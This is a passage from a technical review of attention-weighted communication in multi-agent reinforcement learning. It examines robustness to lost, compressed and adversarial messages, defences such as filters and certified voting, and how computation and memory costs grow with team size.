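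Limits on both keys and values would bound the damage a bad message can do. If queries and keys all have length 1 and the receiver scores each message by their dot product, scores lie between −1 and 1. After the softmax, one message's weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times another's, so no message among ten can have a weight above about 0.45.

### Attention when nine messages in ten are lost

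Hu and colleagues ran the most informative recent test of attention under message loss. Their StarCraft agents broadcast a compact summary of their situation and their last action, and a transformer weights the messages by softmax. For each battle scenario, they trained a team with perfect communication and froze its networks. They then dropped 90% of the messages on every link, so that a typical gap lasted ten steps, and compared several ways of filling the gaps. The table shows win rates over 1,000 battles.

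| Battle | All messages arrive | Gaps left out | Last message reused | Gaps filled by the team's own model | No messages | Herald |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines a side | 81.8% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 36.8% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots a side | 80.8% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 36.0% | 50.6% | 79.3% |
| 3 stalkers v 3 zealots | 93.0% | 81.4% | 74.0% | 51.6% | 70.9% | 91.6% |
| 5 marines v 6 marines | 39.3% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 30.1% |
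| Corridor, 6 agents | 57.9% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 52.5% |

In every battle, leaving the missing senders out of the softmax worked better than having no messages. On average, it kept 60% of the win rate with perfect communication, compared with 44% for a team without messages. In the two hardest battles, though, it lost more than three quarters of that win rate.

The fifth column shows a direct test of whether learned weights filter out bad information. The agents' built-in model of how the game unfolds replaced every missing message with a guess, and the attention network received no indication that these were guesses. In four of the five battles, the team did worse than with no messages. A receiver that could recognise unhelpful messages and give them little weight should have avoided this, but these agents had never encountered such messages while learning to communicate.

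Herald, the system that Hu and colleagues propose, makes better guesses at missing messages and weights them by confidence. A recurrent network tracks the team's state from the messages that arrive and predicts each missing one, along with a confidence c between 0 and 1. Herald adds log c to the predicted message's score before the softmax. This multiplies the exponential of the score by c, so a guess with a confidence of 0.1 gets a tenth of the weight of a real message with the same score. Herald preserved 92% of the original win rate on average.

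Most of that gain seems to come from the predictions. In the corridor battle, Herald won 39 points more than the team that left gaps out, and its result fell by less than five points when the confidence score wasn't trained. The experiment included no team that averaged messages, so it doesn't show whether attention handles lost messages better than averaging does.

A gradual decline in performance as messages are lost is not by itself evidence that attention protects a team. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), teams of four robots trained with full communication and then lost up to 95% of their messages. Their performance fell smoothly as losses increased. The paper attributes this to replanning, in which each robot plans only a short sequence of actions and revises it whenever new information arrives.

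### MARC and compressed messages

*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* introduces MARC, in which agents use attention to compose their messages, and tests it with lossy compression. Each agent encodes its observation as a draft message and computes a query from that draft. The keys and values come from all the agents' observations. The attention-weighted sum of the values gives the agent's final message, ten numbers that its teammates use alongside their own observations.

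MARC also has an added training task. A recurrent network takes earlier messages and observations and predicts what an agent will observe next, and its squared error joins the usual error from the reward. The idea is that a message which helps to predict an observation must contain information about it. The paper supports this with a theorem:

H(o | o⁻) ≥ H(o | o⁻, m⁻),

where H measures uncertainty, o is the next observation, and o⁻ and m⁻ are the previous observations and messages. The inequality is correct, but it holds for any messages whatever. With meaningless ones the two sides are equal. It therefore gives no reason to expect that MARC's messages will be more informative than another system's.

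Without compression, MARC generally did better than the other systems in StarCraft battles, a ten-car traffic junction and a tree-cutting game. In a predator-prey task that penalised any predator for trying to catch prey alone, only MARC and CommNet succeeded at the two highest penalties. CommNet averages its messages, while TarMAC, which failed, uses attention, so attention alone evidently didn't determine which systems succeeded.

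The compression tests used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. For example, the message (3, 5) becomes 16, which reflects the sum, and −2.8, which reflects the difference. If the sender transmits only the 16, the receiver rebuilds (4, 4), which keeps the average but loses the difference. MARC's agents learned to play with messages cut from ten numbers to between eight and two. Performance fell as compression increased, though in one task a team using VDN with compressed messages still did much better than VDN without communication.

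The experiment can't show that attention causes this robustness. MARC's attention module computes its weights before the messages are compressed, so the weights don't respond to the damage. The experiment compressed messages only for MARC, not for CommNet or TarMAC, and didn't include a version of MARC with equal weights. The agents also trained with compression, so they could learn messages that survive it, and perhaps agents with any trainable form of communication could do the same.

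The evidence for the added task is not much stronger. When the experimenters removed the task, they compared the messages but reported no rewards. Numbers in the messages ranged from about −10 to 10 without the task and from −4 to 4 with it, and the entropy of one agent's messages fell from 2.07 without the task to 1.28 with it. The experimenters interpret this as a sign of more precise messages. But dividing every number by 2.5 would lower the entropy by about 0.9 (with natural logarithms) without changing the content, so rescaling alone could explain the drop.

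In MARC's formulas, an agent needs values from all its teammates before it has a message to compress. Compression therefore shortens only the second of two exchanges, unless those values also pass through the compressed channel.

*Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares generating messages with and without attention, a comparison that MARC lacks. In its task, agents inspect objects and map a grid world, and the channel cuts off the end of each message. The attention system generates messages in sequence, so that the first part is useful without the rest. One rival system also generates messages in sequence but uses an ordinary network instead of attention. The attention system had a competitive average return and performed more reliably at the lowest bandwidths.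 However, the attention is in the model that writes the messages, so we can conclude little from this result about receivers that weight their senders.

Niu and colleagues call MAGIC "robust to stochasticity" because it scored more often than competing methods in simulated football, where events are partly random and only a goal earns a reward. The messages arrived intact, so the result isn't evidence about any of the five faults.

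### A sender that misleads on purpose

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, tested TarMAC against a saboteur. They trained a team at the traffic junction with unaltered messages. Then they picked one car at random and trained a separate network to lower the team's reward by altering that car's messages. The car kept driving normally, which made it harder to detect. The table shows success rates with 95% confidence intervals over five runs. The last column shows results with a message filter added.

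| Traffic junction | Honest messages | One misleading sender | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, up to 5 cars | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| Hard, up to 20 cars | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.8 ± 7.3% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

On the easy map, one bad sender raised the failure rate from 0.1% to about 13%, so TarMAC's learned weights did not protect the team. On the hard map, the interval is too wide to be sure of any effect. Xue and colleagues also attacked CommNet, in a predator-prey game. Before training, the attacker added what amounted to random noise, and the team's score hardly changed. After training, it lowered the score by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in another. We can't tell from these figures whether CommNet's averaging or TarMAC's attention is more vulnerable, because the tasks differ and, with only three predators, the attacker supplied half the messages that each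 of the others received.

Random and deliberate interference also had different effects in the tests of Herald. In the corridor battle, still with 90% of honest messages lost, Hu and colleagues injected three kinds of false message. Old messages presented as new did the least harm. Random changes to 10 of a message's 33 fields sometimes helped, because the other 23 fields gave the receiver accurate information it would otherwise have missed. Changes chosen to alter the receiver's decision did the most harm. They clearly lowered the win rate even at the lowest injection rate, 10%, at which false messages were as common as honest ones. A team that passes a test with random noise may still be easy to mislead.

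Attention does better when agents train against bad teammates from the start. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), some agents exploit the rest of their team, and agents use attention to combine what they observe of their teammates' behavior. The paper compares attention with other ways of combining the same information, keeping the training identical. It then trains an opponent to exploit each version as fully as it can. Averaging scored 1.78, a related pooling method 1.75, and attention 1.37, with lower scores meaning less exploitation.

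A recurrent network did better than attention in the milder conflicts. In the most severe, attention scored 1.16 ± 0.20 and the recurrent network 1.99 ± 1.50. The paper therefore credits adaptive ways of combining information, "not attention per se", and describes attention's advantage as stability. This is the best controlled evidence that learned weights can protect a team, but the agents weighted teammates' observed behaviour rather than messages, and behaviour may be harder to fake than an attention key.

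### Checking what a message contains

A receiver can also judge a message by its content. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, give the example of an agent that hears "the target is at (1, 1)" after it has already searched (1, 1) and found nothing. Their system, ADMAC, starts from the preferences an agent has on its own and adds the influence of each message separately:

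v = v₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ f(o, mⱼ).

Here v₀ and v hold one number for each possible action, and f(o, mⱼ) is the recommendation derived from message j given the agent's observation o. A softmax turns v into action probabilities. A separate network estimates the reliability wⱼ, between 0 and 1, from the message, the observation and the agent's memory.

Suppose a car's own preferences are 1 for gas and 0 for brake, and a false message adds 3 to brake. At full weight, the car has an 88% probability of braking. If the network gives the message a reliability of 0.1, the probability falls to 33%. Unlike attention weights, reliability weights don't have to add up to one, so the car can give every message a low weight at once.

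To train the reliability network, Yu and colleagues replaced a third of the messages with random ones and another third with messages designed to mislead. They labelled a message reliable if it supported the action the agent would have taken without interference. They report that ADMAC was more robust than the alternatives, including TarMAC without any defence, in three tasks and under four kinds of attack, one of which was random noise. They also prove that lowering wⱼ weakens the message's push towards the action it supports most. The proof doesn't guarantee that the network will recognise a false message, and often it can't, because agents communicate when the receiver doesn't know what the sender knows.

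The filter in the traffic junction table has a detector that estimates which messages are malicious and a second network that tries to restore their original content. Xue and colleagues showed how fragile this defence is by freezing a filter that protected CommNet and retraining the attacker. The team's score fell by about 30% in one version of predator-prey and 20% in the other. The researchers then trained whole populations of attackers and filters against each other. For TarMAC, the resulting defence improved the expected reward by only 4% to 5% over a single filter.

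Herald also compares messages with one another. Its verifier first uses the history to predict what a sender is likely to report, and measures how far the actual message differs from that prediction. It then compares the message with others that arrived at the same step, using attention that gives less weight to less trustworthy messages. Hu and colleagues normalise the lengths of the keys and queries and cap the length of the values, for the reasons given earlier. The verifier restored much of the team's performance, even when false messages were more frequent than in training. However, the researchers trained a separate verifier for each kind of attack, so the results don't show how well a verifier would handle a kind it wasn't trained on.

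### Outvoting the bad messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee, using a method that doesn't need to identify the false messages. An agent learns to act on a small random subset of its messages. After training, it works out which action it would choose for every possible subset of that size, then takes the most common action if actions are discrete, or the median if they are continuous.

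In a team of ten, each agent receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. If two of the nine are false, 21 pairs contain only honest messages and 15 contain at least one false one, so any action with more than 15 votes has the support of at least one honest pair. When actions are continuous, the agent uses the median, which always lies within the range the honest pairs recommend because they are the majority. If the honest pairs recommend speeds between 40 and 50 miles an hour, the car will drive within that range, whatever the false messages contain.

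The guarantee holds only if fewer than half the messages are false and the subsets are small enough. With three false messages in nine, only 15 of the 36 possible pairs contain no false message, so the guarantee fails for pairs. Single-message subsets would still work with up to four false messages, but an agent that acts on one message at a time can't combine what different teammates know. For discrete actions, the vote must also be decisive enough. Using pairs also means the agent has to run its network 36 times per action instead of once. It can sample fewer subsets, but then the guarantee holds only with high probability.

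In food-collecting and stock-management tasks with nine and ten agents, this method earned about as much reward with one or two misleading senders as with none. With three, more than its guarantee covers, it still did better than its rivals. Agents without a defence sometimes earned less than agents that couldn't communicate. Adversarial training, in which agents practise against an attacker, was no better than having no defence. Researchers are still pursuing it, and *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) applies it to two systems that learn whom to communicate with.

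Voting works because honest messages usually overlap. If only one teammate has seen the prey, its message appears in just 8 of the 36 pairs, and the other 28 can outvote it as they would a liar. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) suggests that language-model teams face the same trade-off, since the dilution that limits a saboteur's influence also wastes an expert's knowledge. Attention is most useful when one message matters far more than the rest, which is also when a vote among subsets is least able to use that message.

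## What does attention cost as the team grows?

Attention needs far fewer runs of an agent's network than voting among subsets of messages, but it also has a reputation for requiring a lot of computation. Wittner writes that scoring every pair of agents causes "substantial computational overhead during both training and execution", which makes attention harder to use in large teams, but gives no measurement for this. In the same review, Wittner calls attention-based methods more efficient than sending every message to everyone, and says that fully connected messaging without attention also scales badly.

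To judge these claims, we need to consider four costs separately: arithmetic, messages sent, memory used in training, and total time. They grow at different rates, and attention causes only some of them.

### Multiplications per agent and per team

In TarMAC, Das and colleagues used keys of 16 numbers and values of 32. A receiver does 16 multiplications to score each message and 32 to weight its value. In a team of N agents, each agent processes N messages, including its own, so it does 48N multiplications per communication round and the whole team does 48N². For a team of 100, that is 4,800 multiplications per agent and 480,000 in total.

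Each agent also runs a gated recurrent unit, the part of its network that updates its hidden state of 128 numbers. This unit applies three sets of weights to its input and its old hidden state. If the input also has 128 numbers, it needs

3 × (128 × 128 + 128 × 128) = 98,304 multiplications,

however many teammates the agent has. In a team of 100, weighting the messages therefore takes about 5% as many multiplications as the recurrent unit. The two become equal at 98,304/48 = 2,048 agents.

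| Cost per step for the whole team | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications to weight messages | 4,800 | 480,000 | 48 million |
| Multiplications in recurrent units | 0.98 million | 9.8 million | 98 million |
| Messages over separate links | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Messages over a shared broadcast channel | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

This count assumes one attention head and one round. It leaves out the N exponentials each receiver computes for the softmax, and the layers that produce the query, key and value. Those layers take 8,192 multiplications per agent, more than the weighting itself until the team reaches about 170 agents. A second round repeats all of this and adds 20,480 multiplications per agent for the layer that updates the hidden state between rounds. With 100 agents, most of each agent's arithmetic in a second round therefore doesn't depend on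 team size.

Averaging also takes more work as N grows, because a receiver that averages values of 32 numbers has to add up 32N numbers. The extra work for attention is mainly the 16N multiplications for the scores and the 32N that apply the weights.

Averaging takes less computation than ordinary attention when one machine computes the inputs for the whole team, as a simulator does in training. The machine can add up all the values once to get a total S, then compute agent j's average as (S − vⱼ)/(N − 1), so the team's total work grows with N instead of N². Ordinary attention can't share the sum because every receiver weights the messages differently.

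Linear attention makes sharing possible again. As *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) explains, it replaces the exponential of the score with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a fixed function applied to the query and the key separately. The weighted sum then becomes

Σᵢ (φ(qⱼ) · φ(kᵢ)) vᵢ = φ(qⱼ) × Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)vᵢ,

divided by the sum of the weights. The sum on the right is a table of 16 × 32 = 512 numbers, and it is the same for every receiver. If φ leaves the key length at 16, the machine needs about 512 multiplications per sender to build the table and 512 per receiver to use it. The total of 1,024N is lower than 48N² in teams of more than about 21 agents.

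An agent that processes its own messages gains nothing from this, because it would have to build the table by itself, using 512 multiplications per message instead of 48. *SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) mentions a related limitation, which is that methods of this kind save work only when there are more agents than entries in each hidden vector.

### A network for every pair

Some designs, such as MAGIC's scheduler, run a small neural network on every pair of agents.

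Suppose such a network takes two hidden states of 128 numbers each, has a middle layer of 64 units, and outputs two scores, one for keeping the link and one for cutting it. It needs 256 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 16,512 multiplications per pair, about 340 times the 48 needed for TarMAC's weighting. For six teammates, an agent does more arithmetic in this network than in its recurrent unit. A team of 100 agents needs 163 million multiplications in total.

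Wittner's claim fits these designs much better. But the program can avoid most of the computation in this example because the first layer is linear. It can transform each agent's hidden state once and then add the two results for each pair. Each pair then requires only 64 additions and the last layer's 128 multiplications.

The trick doesn't work for G2ANet, which processes the pairs with a recurrent network. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the program has to go through an agent's 99 pairs in order, even on a processor that can do thousands of multiplications at once.

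Computation also grows faster when an agent computes attention between all the objects it sees. In UPDeT, an earlier transformer system that Park and colleagues use as a baseline, every object in an agent's view attends to every other, so the computation per agent grows with n², where n is the number of objects. If all N agents see the whole team, the team's total grows with N³. Park and colleagues let only the agent's own query attend to the objects, so the computation per agent grows in proportion to n. TarMAC already scaled this way, because each receiver uses one query for all its messages.

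### Most of the traffic would be there anyway

If each of N agents sends a message to every other agent over a separate link, the team sends N(N − 1) messages per round. On a radio channel that every agent can hear, N transmissions are enough. At 1,536 bits per TarMAC message, a team of 100 sends about 15.2 million bits per round over separate links and about 154,000 by broadcast.

Traffic grows rapidly with team size because every agent sends to every other agent. This also happens in CommNet, where agents average the messages they receive and send as many as agents that use attention. Attention only adds a key to each message, which makes up a third of the message in TarMAC.

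A central relay reduces the number of transmissions needed for averaging to N + 1. Each of the N agents sends the relay one message, and the relay broadcasts the total, from which each agent subtracts its own contribution. Attention takes 2N transmissions, because each agent sends its query along with its message and the relay has to return a different result to each agent.

Sending messages can easily take more time than computing with them. Suppose each agent has a modest processor that does 100 million multiplications a second, and the team shares a radio channel of one million bits per second. With 100 agents, weighting the messages takes about 0.05 milliseconds and running the recurrent unit takes about 1 millisecond. Broadcasting the messages takes 154 milliseconds, even without packet headers or collisions. Removing the keys from the messages would save 51 of those milliseconds, about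 a thousand times as long as the weighting takes.

Cutting links reduces traffic but doesn't necessarily change how it grows with team size. In CommFormer's main experiments, each agent could send to 40% of the team, which means about 4,000 links for a team of 100 and 400,000 for a team of 1,000. The CommFormer paper, *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective*, also reports that harder tasks with more agents needed a larger share of the links. If each agent could send to at most K others, a team of N agents would send at most KN messages, so for a fixed K this limit would grow only in proportion to team size.

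Having fewer links does not necessarily reduce the arithmetic in CommFormer. Its formulas give every pair of agents a score, then set the score to minus infinity where there is no link, so that the softmax gives it a weight of zero. For a team of 100, a program that follows these formulas computes all 10,000 scores and discards the 6,000 for pairs without a link.

### Memory for stored weights

In training, backpropagation needs the attention weights again after the agents have acted, so an ordinary program stores them. The memory this takes is

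(number of steps in the batch) × N² × (bytes per number)

for each head and each round. On MAgent, Li and colleagues trained their system, ExpoComm, with batches of 32 episodes. If each episode lasts 200 steps, a batch contains 6,400 steps. At 4 bytes per number, the weights take 256 MB for 100 agents and 25.6 GB for 1,000.

The program also stores the hidden states. For the same batch, these take 6,400 × N × 128 × 4 bytes, or 328 MB for 100 agents and 3.3 GB for 1,000. The weights take less memory than the hidden states in teams of fewer than 128 agents with one head, or fewer than 32 with four heads. Memory is more likely than arithmetic to limit team size, because with 1,000 agents a few heads or an extra round would exceed the capacity of most graphics processors.

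But the program doesn't have to store the whole table of weights. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, works through the table in small blocks and recomputes the weights when backpropagation needs them. *Transformer Based Linear Attention with Optimized GPU Kernel Implementation* (2025) reports that FlashAttention's memory use grows with ND, where D is the length of the vectors, compared with N² + ND for ordinary attention. The time grows with N²D for both.

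That paper tested a language-model layer with 16 heads on a batch of four texts, each 10,000 tokens long. Ordinary attention ran out of memory, while FlashAttention-2 needed 1.5 GB. The layer has 4 × 16 × 10,000² = 6.4 billion attention weights, as many as the team of 1,000 agents would have in the batch above. The vectors were longer than TarMAC's, which makes the test harder. So the 25.6 GB comes from storing the weights, and a program can avoid it without changing what the agents compute.

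Other parts of training also use a lot of memory. Li and colleagues write that hardware limits made it hard to store MAgent's large observations for later training, and they compressed these observations for every method they implemented themselves, including agents that don't communicate.

### Six days of training

Vora and colleagues trained CommFormer and their own system, SCoUT, directly on large MAgent battles, with 4 million steps planned for each run. After six days, about four times as long as SCoUT took, CommFormer had completed about half of its training with 81 agents a side and 35% with 100. The table gives these figures as time per step.

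| System | Share completed | Days | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 100% | about 1.5 | 0.03 |
| CommFormer, 81 agents | 50% | 6 | 0.26 |
| CommFormer, 100 agents | 35% | 6 | 0.37 |

CommFormer was about 8 times slower per step than SCoUT with 81 agents and 11 times slower with 100. At those speeds, its full training would have taken 12 days with 81 agents and 17 days with 100, a 43% increase for 23% more agents. If training time grew in proportion to N², where N is the number of agents, the increase would be 52%, but the percentages are rounded, and two team sizes are too few to establish a growth rate.

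Weighting the messages probably explains very little of the 0.37 seconds. CommFormer uses vectors of 64 numbers, so with 100 agents, one plain attention layer needs 128 × 100² = 1.28 million multiplications to score and add up the messages. Suppose training goes through every step 15 times, the most in CommFormer's own experiments, and backpropagation triples the work of each pass. The total is then about 59 million multiplications per step, which would take 0.06 milliseconds on a graphics processor doing one trillion a second.

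Real programs run well below a processor's top speed on small tables, and CommFormer has several attention layers. But the observed time is about 6,000 times longer, so most of it must come from something else.

One candidate is the extra information CommFormer attaches to each link. Its score for a receiver i and a sender j is

sᵢⱼ = (oᵢ + rᵢⱼ) WqᵀWk (oⱼ + rⱼᵢ),

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the agents' encoded observations, Wq and Wk are learned matrices, and rᵢⱼ and rⱼᵢ are learned vectors that describe the link in each direction. In ordinary attention, an agent has one query for all senders. Here it has a different query for every sender, and each sender has a different key for every receiver. If the program computes the formula as written, a layer for 100 agents needs about 82 million multiplications for the queries and keys alone. A complete plain attention layer of the same size needs 2.5 million.

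These vectors could also take a lot of memory. CommFormer's experiments used batches of 3,200 steps. At that batch size, one table of scores for 100 agents would take 128 MB, but a table with 64 numbers for every pair would take 8.2 GB. Five such tables would take more than 40 GB.

Li and colleagues excluded any run that needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory. They report no results for CommFormer on their infrastructure benchmark, even with 50 agents, and the memory limit is the only reason they give that could explain the omission. But the table above would take only 2 GB with 50 agents, so either the program kept many such tables or something else used most of the memory. They attribute the heavy memory use to learning which pairs of agents to link, but publish no measurements that would separate the memory used for this from the memory used for attention.

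CommFormer also has a decoder that chooses actions one agent at a time. It chooses agent 1's action, uses that to choose agent 2's, and so on, so a team of 100 needs 100 decoder passes in a row before it can act. If each pass reprocesses the whole team, the program computes a million attention scores per decoder layer, compared with 10,000 for a single pass.

If passing an action to the next agent takes 5 milliseconds, the hundredth agent waits about half a second. Running many games in parallel can spread out this delay in a simulator, but not on real robots. During training updates, the decoder handles all the agents at once because their actions are already known, so the delay occurs mainly when agents are choosing actions.

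Searching for the communication graph adds a third kind of work to training. CommFormer alternates between updating its networks and updating the graph, and its formulation uses a separate set of games for each. *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* adds a second training stage for its gates while the graph stays fixed.

SCoUT also does work for every pair of agents. Each agent produces a score for every possible recipient, and during training a small network estimates how useful a message from one agent to another would be. Receivers combine their messages with softmax weights, as in TarMAC. Its training still finished in about a day and a half, so work that grows with N² evidently doesn't make training impractical at 100 agents.

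The comparison is limited because each SCoUT agent sends to at most one other agent per step, so the softmax handles at most 100 messages across the whole team, compared with 4,000 on CommFormer's links. We still can't divide the six days precisely among CommFormer's parts, because neither Vora and colleagues nor CommFormer's designers timed it with each part removed in turn. The link vectors and the one-by-one actions seem much more likely causes than the attention weights.

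### The critic grows too

Centralised training can take a lot of computation even for agents that never communicate. TarMAC's critic takes in the hidden states and actions of the whole team. If its first layer has 128 units, the hidden states alone require 128 × 128N = 16,384N multiplications. With 100 agents that is 1.6 million, more than three times as many as weighting the messages requires. The two counts are equal at about 340 agents. The number of weights in that layer also grows with the team, so a critic trained for 100 agents doesn't fit a team of 200.

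*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) makes the stronger claim that centralised components typically limit such methods to a few dozen agents, but SCoUT and ExpoComm both use centralised training with 100 learning agents. SCoUT keeps its critic small by estimating one value for each of ten groups instead of for each agent.

The decentralised method in that paper ran with up to 1,000 agents, and its execution time grew in proportion to N. Training took just 26.7 minutes on an ordinary 16-core processor because the experimenters trained only two policies, one for each type of building, and copied them to all the agents. The paper therefore shows that a large team can run with little computation, but it gives little evidence of how much computation it would take to teach 1,000 agents to communicate.

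### Timing attention by itself

The cleanest experiment would be to time the same network with learned weights and with equal weights at several team sizes. Recent papers approximate this experiment in different ways.

*Vejde* (2025) reports training times for two kinds of policy that operate on graphs. The policy with attention took much longer to train in some domains and also scored lower. The paper attributes the extra time to the quadratic growth of attention. But the nodes of these graphs aren't agents that send messages. Attention also covers every pair of nodes, while the other policy passes information only between neighbouring nodes, so the difference could come from the number of connections rather than from weighting them.

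*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* compares attention with averaging inside the same StarCraft system, but reports win rates rather than running times. In two of three battles, attention did better when messages could travel only one hop, but averaging did as well when they could travel N/2 or N hops, with one communication round per hop. The paper suggests that averaging could save computation when messages travel that far.

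The saving is real only if the team would use that many rounds anyway. For ten agents, N/2 hops means five rounds. With TarMAC's message sizes, five rounds of averaging need 160N additions per agent, while one round of attention needs 48N multiplications and about as many additions. The five rounds also require five times as many messages. In the third and hardest battle, teams using attention won more often at every number of hops.

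Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RAVEN* that one version of the RAVEN system needs 82% to 98% fewer arithmetic operations during execution than three rivals, including ExpoComm. These counts cover each whole system, so they don't isolate the operations used to combine messages. Each RAVEN message is one of four symbols, or 2 bits.

RAVEN's other version does use dot-product attention. A sender's key depends only on which of four symbols it sent, so there are only four possible keys. However large the team is, a receiver can compute four scores and look up the right one for each message. But it can't distinguish between two senders that chose the same symbol, because they get the same score.

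Even a careful count of operations can be a poor predictor of running time. In the test with 10,000 tokens, linear attention needs dozens of times fewer multiplications than FlashAttention-2, according to the formulas. Yet a forward pass took 100 milliseconds with both FlashAttention-2 and one linear method, and 25 milliseconds with the linear method that the paper introduces. Much of the difference came from how well each program used the graphics processor. Agent teams have far fewer than 10,000 members, so there is even less arithmetic to save and the quality of the program matters more.

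## Can selective communication work with a hundred agents or more?

Researchers have trained teams of 100 agents that communicate and do well at their tasks, and at that size weighting the messages takes little computation. But the weights add up to one, so every extra message takes some weight away from the useful ones. The systems that have worked with a hundred agents or more mostly avoid this by limiting how many messages each agent receives.

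### One useful message in a crowd

Suppose a receiver gives N − 1 messages the same score s and gives the one it needs a score of s + δ, where δ is the lead. The softmax then gives the useful message a weight of

exp(s + δ) / [exp(s + δ) + (N − 1) × exp(s)] = 1 / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−δ)).

*SSA* (2025), which studies the softmax in language models, uses the same expression as a lower bound on the top weight when every other score is at least δ lower. If δ is 4, exp(−δ) is about 0.018, so the top weight among ten messages is at least 1/(1 + 9 × 0.018), or about 0.86.

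The useful message keeps exactly half the weight when (N − 1) × exp(−δ) = 1, which requires a lead of δ = ln(N − 1).

| Messages | Weight with a lead of 4 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 6.9 |

The required lead grows slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in messages. A team that trains at full size can probably learn the larger lead, since making queries and keys 23% longer raises a lead of 4.6 to 6.9. This is harder for a team that trains with few agents and adds more later, because its learned matrices no longer change.

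*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all scores stay between fixed limits, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of messages, N, grows. TarMAC's scores stay within such limits after training because the numbers in its hidden state lie between −1 and 1. Limiting the lengths of queries and keys to 1, as a protection against misleading senders, makes the problem worse, because a message can then get at most 45% of the weight among ten messages and 7% among a hundred.

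A message with a small weight can still be useful. Suppose the useful value is 1 and the others scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The useful message then contributes exp(δ)/√(N − 1) times as much as the noise. For a lead of δ = 4, this ratio is 18 with ten messages, 5.5 with a hundred and 1.7 with a thousand. Averaging gives a ratio 55 times lower at every size, so attention keeps its advantage even as both methods get worse. If the number of useful messages grows in proportion to the team, their combined weight doesn't shrink. When one message in ten is useful and has a lead of 4, the useful messages together hold 86% of the weight in a team of any size.

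A receiver can also sharpen its weights by dividing every score by a number T, called the temperature. The lead becomes δ/T, so keeping half the weight requires T = δ/ln(N − 1). For a lead of 4, that is 1.8 with ten messages and 0.58 with a thousand. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested temperature scaling on a task based on the card game SET, using an attention layer with weights set by hand. The best temperature for 8 cards stopped working at 48 cards, and the best for 32 cards stopped working at 256. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs of cards worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

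Sharpening helps less when the scores are slightly wrong. In another experiment, *Attention at Absolute Zero* trained networks to pick the item with the highest priority from sets of at most 16. At a temperature of zero, which puts all the weight on the top score, the networks picked correctly in only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. Their learned scores had small errors that rarely mattered among 16 items but decided the ranking among thousands of nearly equal ones. A team trained with ten agents may have the same trouble with a thousand, however sharp its softmax is.

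### MAGAT weights only its neighbours' messages

The simplest way to keep the number of messages small is to ignore distant agents. ATOC did this with 50 agents by forming groups only among neighbours. *Message-Aware Graph Attention Networks for Large-Scale Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) combined the same restriction with soft attention in a system called MAGAT.

Each robot in their simulation has to cross a grid with obstacles and reach its own goal without colliding. It sees only the area around it and, if the goal is farther away, the goal's direction. At every step:

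1. An image-processing network turns the robot's view into a vector x of up to 128 numbers.
2. The robot sends x to every robot within a fixed distance.
3. Robot i scores each neighbour j with xᵢWxⱼ, where W is a learned matrix that does the work of both the query and key layers.
4. A softmax over the neighbours turns these scores into weights, after a function that shrinks negative scores.
5. The robot combines the weighted messages with its own vector and chooses one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay.

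MAGAT learns by imitation instead of from reward. A central planner with access to the whole map computed near-optimal paths for 30,000 cases with ten robots on a 20-by-20 grid. The network trained on 21,000 of these cases to reproduce the planner's moves. When it failed on a training case, the planner solved the situation and added the solution to the training data. The results therefore show whether attention scales when a team can copy good examples, which is easier than finding good behaviour by trial and error.

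A case counts as a success only if every robot reaches its goal within three times as many steps as the planner needed. With 100 robots on a 65-by-65 grid, MAGAT succeeded in 91% of cases, compared with 83% when the same network gave all neighbours equal weight. Each figure comes from 1,000 cases, so the 8-point difference is about five times its sampling error, although that error doesn't include variation between training runs.

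The advantage depended on long messages:

| Numbers per message | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGAT | 91% | 85% | 81% | 78% |
| Equal weights | 83% | 78% | 82% | 77% |

With shorter messages, MAGAT loses 13 points in these figures and the network with equal weights loses 6, although Li, Lin and colleagues write that shorter messages hurt MAGAT less. At 32 numbers or fewer per message, the two networks perform almost equally. Part of the loss comes from the robot compressing its own observation along with the message. When each robot kept its full observation for its own use, MAGAT did about as well with 16 numbers per message as it had with 128.

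A version with four attention heads also ran with 1,000 robots, a hundred times as many as in training, on a 200-by-200 grid. It succeeded in over 80% of 50 cases and took about 21 minutes of computation per case, compared with more than nine hours for the planner. In most of the failures, only a small share of the robots missed their goals, since at least 98.6% reached them in every large test.

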